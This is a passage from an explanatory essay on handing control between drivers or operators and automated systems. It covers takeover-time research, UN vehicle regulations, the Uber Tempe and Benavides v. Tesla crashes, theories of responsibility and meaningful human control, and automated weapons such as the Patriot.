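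Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impossible. This follows from what she says about fading skill, but she did not test it. Practice can fail if it is too unlike the emergency, as it did for the pilots of Flight 447. BEA criticises exercises in which trainees know roughly what is coming, because they don't experience the surprise that can disrupt a crew's teamwork. But Bainbridge warns that people would stop trusting the real system if it were used to surprise them with faults.

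Bainbridge says the response to failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning must be automatic and reliable, not left to an operator. If this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

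## Taking back control of a car

Drivers of partly automated cars may face the kind of sudden failure that Bainbridge would not leave to an operator. For example, a load can fall off a lorry or the lane markings can disappear without warning. Whether drivers can cope depends on how long a takeover lasts and when it begins.

### Who watches and who responds

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. From level 0 to level 2, the driver has to watch the road and respond to whatever happens, even though at level 2, called partial automation, the car both steers and controls its speed. At level 3, the car monitors the road, and the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car issues a takeover request. At levels 4 and 5, the car does not need anyone to respond. A level 4 car can drive itself only in certain conditions, while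 a level 5 car can do so wherever a person could drive.

A level 2 driver supervises a system that may fail without warning, while a level 3 driver only has to remain able to respond to a warning. The two cars may feel much the same to the driver, and Wen and colleagues suggest that people who no longer feel in control of a level 2 car may treat it like a level 3 car.

### From the warning to a steady car

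A takeover consists of several steps, which partly overlap:

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears or feels the request, or sees the hazard | Only the movements that follow |
| Looking | Turns from a screen to the road | When the eyes first move and when they reach the road |
| Moving hands and feet | Puts down a phone, reaches for the wheel and pedals | When the hands touch the wheel |
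| Understanding | Works out why the car needs help and who else is nearby | Mirror checks, or answers to questions afterwards |
| Choosing | Decides to brake, steer or carry on | The first clear input to the wheel or pedals |
| Stabilising | Deals with the hazard and settles into driving | Lane position, steering corrections and speed |

Most studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first clear input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, treat this as the first conscious input. They prefer it to the moment when the hands reach the wheel, which changes little between situations and may be mostly reflex. But a startled driver who grabs the wheel could also turn it by 2 degrees. Takeover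 time therefore shows when the driver began to affect the car's movement, which may be before they understood the situation.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

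The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures differences between the averages, so it understates the differences between individual drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that times also varied more within groups that had a longer average (a correlation of 0.82). In one of the fastest experiments, people braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. With the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds.

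A few slow drivers usually pull up the average time taken to retake control. If a group takes 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, one driver in 20 would need more than 5.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 8. A car that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time to retake control.

To find out what changes the average, the researchers compared conditions within the same experiments:

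| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Much time available instead of little | 1.35 s longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s longer |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound instead of only a visual signal (few studies) | 1.41 s shorter |

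Drivers who have more time to take over use it to check the mirrors or adjust their position in the seat, so the average takeover time partly reflects how fast people thought they had to be rather than how fast they could be. A quick takeover can also be a poor one, because people tend to respond fastest in the most dangerous situations and may then brake or steer too hard.

A handheld device has a large effect mainly because the driver has to put it down. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not hold devices if they might have to take over urgently, and think a display fixed to the car could be safer.

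Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Its factors multiply the takeover time:

T = 2.15 × e^(0.231H + 0.182R)

Here T is the estimated average time, in seconds, for an urgent takeover at level 3 or above, with an audible request and a driver who was looking at something else. H is 1 if the driver was holding a device, and R is 1 if they had to take other road users into account. Each is 0 otherwise. The estimate rises from 2.15 seconds when both are 0 to 3.25 seconds when both are 1.

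These estimates are probably too low for ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many had practised, whereas a car owner may drive for months before the first urgent request to take over. The averages also leave out people who never responded. However, nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may be less hurried because a crash hurts nobody.

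### Drivers with no reason to hurry

Most takeovers on real roads should be routine, for example before a motorway exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied such takeovers in a simulator with 26 people, who were prompted to resume control while either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. Readers were slower, and their times varied more. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at 70 mph (113 km/h). The car would have travelled about 60 metres in the shortest takeover and 800 in the longest.

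The driver who took 25.7 seconds could probably have been much faster in an emergency. But if designers allow too little time for a routine takeover, it becomes an emergency for slower drivers. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) therefore urges designers to look at the range of times, not just the average.

Takeovers in real cars can be much faster. Liang and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half of what Zhang and colleagues found. Simulators may not account for the whole difference, because the manufacturers' figures presumably come from test drives with trained people who were watching the road and expected to intervene.

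### After the first touch of the wheel

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied how long drivers need to stabilize after taking control from the automation. They combined data from two simulator experiments on a city road, in which people took control four times per drive. Drivers' speed and weaving within the lane took eight to ten seconds to stabilize. Their heart rate and skin conductance, two signs of stress or arousal, took longer.

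Other studies found that drivers need longer still. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues had people resume control in a simulator, either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for some time. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* reports that these drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily at 70 mph. The car covers more than a kilometre in that time. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. In another, people said "stable" when they felt able to handle all aspects of driving, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in the experiment's three parts.

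These results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A driver can keep a steady speed without having checked the next lane, and can feel stable while steering badly. But all the figures are several times longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so most drivers have not yet regained full control when they first touch the wheel.

The gap matters most if the driver has to do something difficult straight away. In an earlier experiment by Gruden and others, some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Venturer also describes a study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded immediately to the signal, and so took over promptly by the usual measure, but then braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. Merat and Jamson attributed the less effective braking to reduced situation awareness.

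### How far the car travels in the meantime

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 30 metres during a one-second takeover, 90 metres during a three-second one and 300 metres during a ten-second one. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs another 56 metres to stop. To stop in time, the driver must start braking within

t = D/v − v/2b

where D is the distance at which the hazard comes into view, v is the speed and b is the deceleration. For a hazard 150 metres ahead, t is 5 − 1.9 = 3.1 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it falls to 2 seconds.

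The table shows what happens if the car does nothing by itself and the driver starts to take over when the hazard comes into view.

| Hazard comes into view at | 1 s takeover | 3 s takeover | 10 s takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Hits it at 74 km/h | Hits it at 108 km/h | Hits it at 108 km/h |
| 100 m | Stops 14 m short | Hits it at 98 km/h | Hits it at 108 km/h |
| 150 m | Stops 64 m short | Stops 4 m short | Hits it at 108 km/h |
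| 300 m | Stops 214 m short | Stops 154 m short | Hits it at 108 km/h |
| 400 m | Stops 314 m short | Stops 254 m short | Stops 44 m short |

Dipped headlights might reveal an unlit obstacle only 60 metres ahead, and a bend or a lorry could hide one until it is 100 or 150 metres away. The driver could swerve, which takes less distance than stopping at this speed, but someone who was reading a moment ago may not know whether the next lane is free.

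Poor visibility gives drivers less time to respond, but does not necessarily make them respond faster. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study, 30 people took 3.12 seconds on average to respond, and the distance they could see made no significant difference to that time. If a driver takes 3.12 seconds whether a hazard appears at 150 metres or at 100, the shorter distance leaves 50 metres less for braking.

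Engineers call the time between the request and the point where the car can no longer cope the time budget. Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds, or 210 metres at this speed. Liang and colleagues question whether this is enough, since one study found that drivers had low situation awareness with such a budget. The budgets that other researchers recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget for each situation:

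time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to understand the situation and make the manoeuvre, and it absorbs errors in the prediction. They calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6 seconds from the recommendations they reviewed. This makes a total budget of 8.65 seconds, or 260 metres at 30 m/s. A longer budget is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues describe a study in which 7 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

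A car can give this much notice of a motorway exit, because the exit is on the map, but often not of a fallen load. When a hazard appears late, the car has to brake or steer by itself, or depend on a driver who is already watching the road, as a level 2 driver is required to do.

### What people do when they only supervise

Early evidence suggested that automation leaves drivers with little to do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies in which people rated their workload from 0 to 100%. The average was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and 22.7% when the car also steered. Drivers used the spare capacity for other tasks, completing 112% as many on a display with cruise control alone as when driving manually, and 261% as many when the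 car also steered.

That review put every car that steered and controlled its speed into one category, whether or not the driver had to watch the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, looked only at level 2. They combined results from 41 articles, covering 1,482 participants, and expressed each difference from manual driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

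| Measure | Change with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from what matters for driving | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Other activities, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Workload did not change overall, perhaps because the effort of watching the automation replaces the effort of steering. But when people had a second task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as harder. The older review relied on ratings and included more advanced systems, so the two results do not contradict each other.

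Of the three findings, the one about where drivers look has the strongest support. It held in simulators and on real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where a careful driver might check whether the system is still on. But drivers also looked more at things unrelated to driving and less at the road and mirrors.

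The evidence on phones and other activities is weaker. Three simulator samples account for most of the effect, and there were signs of publication bias. The road studies may underestimate the problem, because in many of them a researcher sat in the car or the rules restricted phone use. Two studies found that only drivers with experience of partial automation spent more time on other activities while using it. If that is typical, experiments with first-time users make supervision look safer than it is after a few months of use.

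### What sensors can tell about a driver

Carmakers monitor level 2 drivers to try to keep them attentive. The older method uses a sensor that measures torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. It detects small steering movements but can miss hands resting lightly on the wheel on a straight road, and an object hung on the wheel can register as a hand. A touch sensor in the rim detects light contact better, but neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

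A camera facing the driver can detect closed eyes, a turned head or a gaze directed at a phone, although sunglasses or poor light may interfere. It cannot measure whether the driver has understood the scene. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminders got people to hold the wheel and look at the road, but some still did not act to stop the car from hitting an object in its path.

Monitoring the driver can still help with timing a takeover request. Liang and colleagues conclude that hand position and gaze direction are among the best-tested predictors of takeover time, while heart rate and similar signals are less reliable. A car that detected a phone in the driver's hand could issue the request 1.3 seconds earlier, or about 40 metres at 30 m/s. This works only for problems the car can predict.

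American regulators have doubted whether some carmakers monitor drivers well enough. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. NHTSA opened a new investigation four months later because crashes had continued after the update. It also began investigating Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver with a camera, after two fatal crashes in which cars hit stationary vehicles at night. In October 2025, it opened another investigation, into Tesla's more capable supervised system, after reports that cars had driven through red lights.

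### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation No. 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Its first version limited them to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Mercedes began selling such a system in Germany in 2022 with a top speed of 60 km/h, which it later raised to 95 km/h.

The system has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond to a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the system slows the car to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop in time if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the normal maximum deceleration for this manoeuvre, so the request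 has to come more than half a kilometre before the event.

If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to brake or swerve by itself rather than rely on those ten seconds. The original version required sensors to detect obstacles at least 46 metres ahead, a distance that a car at 60 km/h covers in 2.8 seconds. The system remains responsible for these fast actions until the driver takes over.

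Drivers must stay available, but they don't have to watch the road. The system has to issue a takeover request if they leave the seat for more than a second or unfasten the belt. It also checks for signs that they are available, such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed at least two kinds of sign within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after 15 more seconds without a response it issues a takeover request. These checks can show that a driver is awake, but a driver absorbed in a film would pass them.

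The regulation also requires more than a hand on the wheel. If a driver responds to a request only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches off, for example because they are looking at the road or mirrors. A driver can look at the road for a moment without understanding what is happening, so this check makes a premature handover less likely but cannot rule it out.

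### Who starts a lane change

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems and requires the car to monitor whether drivers are engaged and warn them when they are not. The car must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, make the warning more insistent if they do not respond, and eventually stop. But at 30 m/s, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds. If a stationary car came into view at that distance just as the driver looked away, and the automation failed to detect it, the crash would happen at about the moment of the first warning.

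The first version of the regulation let a system change lanes only if the driver had ordered the manoeuvre or confirmed the system's proposal. An amendment that took effect in September 2025 also lets the system start manoeuvres itself on motorways, such as overtaking, while the driver supervises and can override it.

The car makes a confirmed lane change only after the driver agrees, so a distracted driver merely stays behind a slow lorry. It makes a system-initiated lane change unless the driver objects. An attentive driver has a few seconds to object, and may have seen a motorcycle approaching from behind that the car has missed. A driver looking at a phone can also object, but may not notice the manoeuvre until the car is already crossing the line.

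## Who answers for a shared action

If a car changes lanes by itself and hits a motorcycle while its driver is looking at a phone, several people have contributed to the crash. The driver did not start the manoeuvre but could have objected to it. Engineers decided how the car would choose its manoeuvres, without knowing about this motorcycle. A court may have to divide the blame among them, and the person who had the most control does not always get the most blame.

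### Machines that nobody can predict

Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it would be wrong to hold either responsible if the machine goes on learning, because neither can then predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that the traditional concepts cannot close.

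Matthias's argument is weaker for devices that do not learn while in use, such as most emergency brakes and muscle stimulators. Being unable to predict an outcome also does not always excuse someone. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot predict the result but has to answer for it, because they knowingly left it to chance. A company that sells a machine knowing it will sometimes fail in unforeseen ways is in a similar position. Matthias's argument still applies if nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of failure.

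A gap may also exist for one kind of responsibility but not another. Some compensation rules require only that a person or company caused the harm in a fairly simple sense, while criminal liability usually depends on what the accused knew, intended and could have done. Someone harmed by an unpredictable machine might therefore receive compensation even though nobody deserves punishment.

### Blaming the nearest person

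People sometimes blame a person who had little control over the action. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room did not show the level of cooling water, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

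Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed certain commands quickly. The screen suggested the machine had delivered no dose, so the technicians repeated the treatment. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the days after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the design.

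Elish picked these cases to illustrate her idea, so they do not show how common the problem is. People can also use the idea to excuse too much, since the nearest operator sometimes could have prevented the accident. Blaming the crew in the first 737 MAX crash, who had never heard of MCAS, would fit her description well, but other cases require a closer look at what the operator could see and do.

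### Control without a hand on the controls

In the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats began to call for "meaningful human control" of weapons without agreeing what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it for autonomous systems in general. They adapted a philosophical theory by Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Their version sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control of an autonomous system.

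The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts, and to respond correctly if those reasons or facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly but would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals. The tracking condition resembles the counterfactual test for shared control, but that test changes the user's command, while tracking concerns reasons that may belong to a designer or a legislator.

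The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- The person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

Philosophers apply the same idea of tracing to a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

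Neither condition requires a person to have a hand on the control. An F-16 pilot who has passed out can satisfy both through what they knew and accepted beforehand, and so can anyone who decides by a rule set in advance. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. Designers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings. For example, if a car cannot deal safely with pedestrians, a separate lane could keep them out of its way.

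Critics can object that this makes control too easy to claim. The system may track the reasons of someone the user has never met, and tracing requires only that one person in the chain be in a position to understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander has meaningful control of a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, if the commander knows this and uses the weapon for an unlawful attack. They reply that control does not make an action right, and in this case it is why the commander is guilty.

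Their tracing condition can also fail in a fairly ordinary situation. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met because nobody both understands the weapon and feels accountable for its use.

But the objection is stronger if the question is who decided on a particular action. An automatic brake could satisfy both conditions through its engineers, even though a driver who does not know the brake exists has not decided to brake.

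### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

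| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
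| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator steered | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg early enough but did not predict where she was going. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no movement history. Its designers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's operators regularly encountered people doing this, and the company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

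Uber introduced the one-second suppression because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her. Even if an alert had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, a driver with the average response time of 1.1 seconds would have pressed the brake only 0.1 seconds before hitting Herzberg. The operator was therefore a useful backup only if she was already watching the road.

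After the suppression, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². If the car had braked at that rate as soon as the system recognised the emergency, it would still have hit Herzberg, who was about 22 metres ahead, at about 28 km/h. The real system would have slowed the car less because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

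Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the car had no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its emergency brake prevented a collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations and assumed perfect sensors, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, also found that the brake prevented a collision with a dummy pedestrian or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

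The operator had a real chance to prevent the crash. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. An average driver who is watching the road can react in that time, though the slowest cannot. But the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

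Uber could have noticed this behaviour, because a camera recorded its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors checked the recordings infrequently, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. A few months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one, which let it test more cars. After the crash it went back to two, stopped suppressing the brakes and left Volvo's emergency braking system switched on.

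The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal fault. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

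Matthias's gap is hard to find here, because Uber could have foreseen both people crossing the road and a bored operator looking at her phone. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the legal outcome better, since only the operator was convicted although company decisions had removed other protections. Elish also quotes the local police chief, who suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. But the operator is not purely a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash by doing her job. The system clearly failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had reason to avoid hitting a person in the road, but the car did not respond to that reason when the person was outside a crosswalk.

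### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

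In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

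The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. Each feature might have helped at a different point. The block would have kept McGee from relying on Autopilot, the camera might have got his attention back, and the automatic braking would have acted if he was still looking for his phone.

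In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla's appeal against the verdict argue that the three features were not standard in 2019, the year by which Florida law judges the car, and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. They also warn that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms. On control, they mainly argue that McGee had overridden the car's assistance by steering and pressing the accelerator. These groups represent manufacturers and insurers with an interest in limiting such claims.

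Pressing the accelerator gave McGee's foot priority over the automation, but this does not show that he decided to override the brakes. A driver who floors the pedal to escape a hazard has a reason to do it, while a driver searching the floor for a phone may not notice how the pedal and the automation interact. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to cars that either a person or an autopilot can drive, and rank human reasons by how close they are to the car's behaviour. McGee's car responded to the pressure of his foot, which was very close to its behaviour, but not to his more general reason to avoid hitting people. He still had a duty to watch the road.

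The jury's 33% reflects how it compared Tesla's fault with McGee's, not how much control Tesla had. If McGee had watched the road, the crash would probably not have happened. If the plaintiffs were right about the missing features, a design that included them would probably have prevented it too. In that case, either side could have prevented all of the harm. Shares of fault can differ from causal influence, just as a robot's blending weight can differ from the user's influence on its movement.

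Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on the $42.6 million Tesla owes in compensation, that would be about $128 million. The appeal was pending when they filed their arguments in July 2026.

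### Weapons that fire in seconds

Some weapons leave people even less time to intervene than a car does. Warships carry guns that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile automatically. In this mode, the crew do not approve each shot, but they can stop the gun if they notice a mistake in time.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can also fire automatically or only on its crew's command. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. A British military board of inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed and that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The crew had about one minute to decide and followed their rules of engagement. Their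 training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. Ten days later, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and noted that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of false identification could kill friendly crews. The board recommended involving operators more, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

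With some rifle sights, the user selects a target and holds the trigger, and the sight delays the shot until it calculates that the bullet will hit. Armies have bought such sights mainly for shooting down small drones. Unlike a preemptive muscle stimulator, the sight acts later than the person would have, so the user has more time to change their mind and release the trigger. But the user does not know exactly when the shot will come. If someone moves behind the target in the last 200 milliseconds or so before the shot, the user will probably react too late.

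| System | Who chose the target | Who chose the moment | Who accepted the risk of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Machine, by criteria set in advance | Machine | Commander who switched it on, and those who set the criteria |
| Patriot that shot down the Tornado | Crew, relying on the machine's classification | Crew, within about a minute | Crew, commanders and those who set the criteria |
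| Rifle sight that times the shot | User | Machine, while the user holds the trigger | User, for what they could foresee when aiming |

Humans approved the shot that killed the Tornado crew, but they relied on the machine's classification and had little opportunity to check it. Requiring a person to approve each attack does not help much if that person receives the same wrong information as the machine.

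### What governments require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from this requirement, including supervised ones that defend occupied bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous, which would include the rifle sight.

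Under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a group of government experts on autonomous weapons must work out elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by 2026. In a General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. Wide support does not mean the main military powers will accept binding limits.

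### A decision for every attack, or rules in advance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views of what control of weapons requires. Asaro and others want a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. A person may recognise something that no rule covers, such as civilians who only appear to be taking part in the fighting. The operator can also choose the target using current information, while a commander who activates a weapon hours earlier cannot know who will be there when it fires. But the Tornado case shows that someone can make such a decision under pressure and still be badly placed to judge.

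Roorda thinks commanders can keep control of a weapon by following proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy it. Commanders would use the weapon only where they can expect it to act as they intend, and would answer for using it anywhere else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require someone to be present at the moment of attack, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider: the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff can switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A commander who follows the procedure without understanding these things does not control the weapon.

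A more pessimistic view is that some actions are too fast for either kind of control to mean much. An operator with two seconds to approve a shot can do little more than react to a signal, and a rule set in advance may not cover a sky full of friendly aircraft. Saxon also warns that armies may accept less human judgement because speed gives them an advantage. Some people who take this view would ban such weapons, while others would confine them to places where almost anything that meets the criteria is a real threat, such as the last few kilometres around a warship at sea.

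Fast automatic fire is easiest to justify when the attacker controls the timing. A ship whose crew wait to be certain about an incoming missile may sink, so holding fire also puts lives at risk. An army planning its own attack can usually wait for better information. If it chooses a weapon that leaves no time for judgement, the people who chose it cannot use its speed as an excuse.
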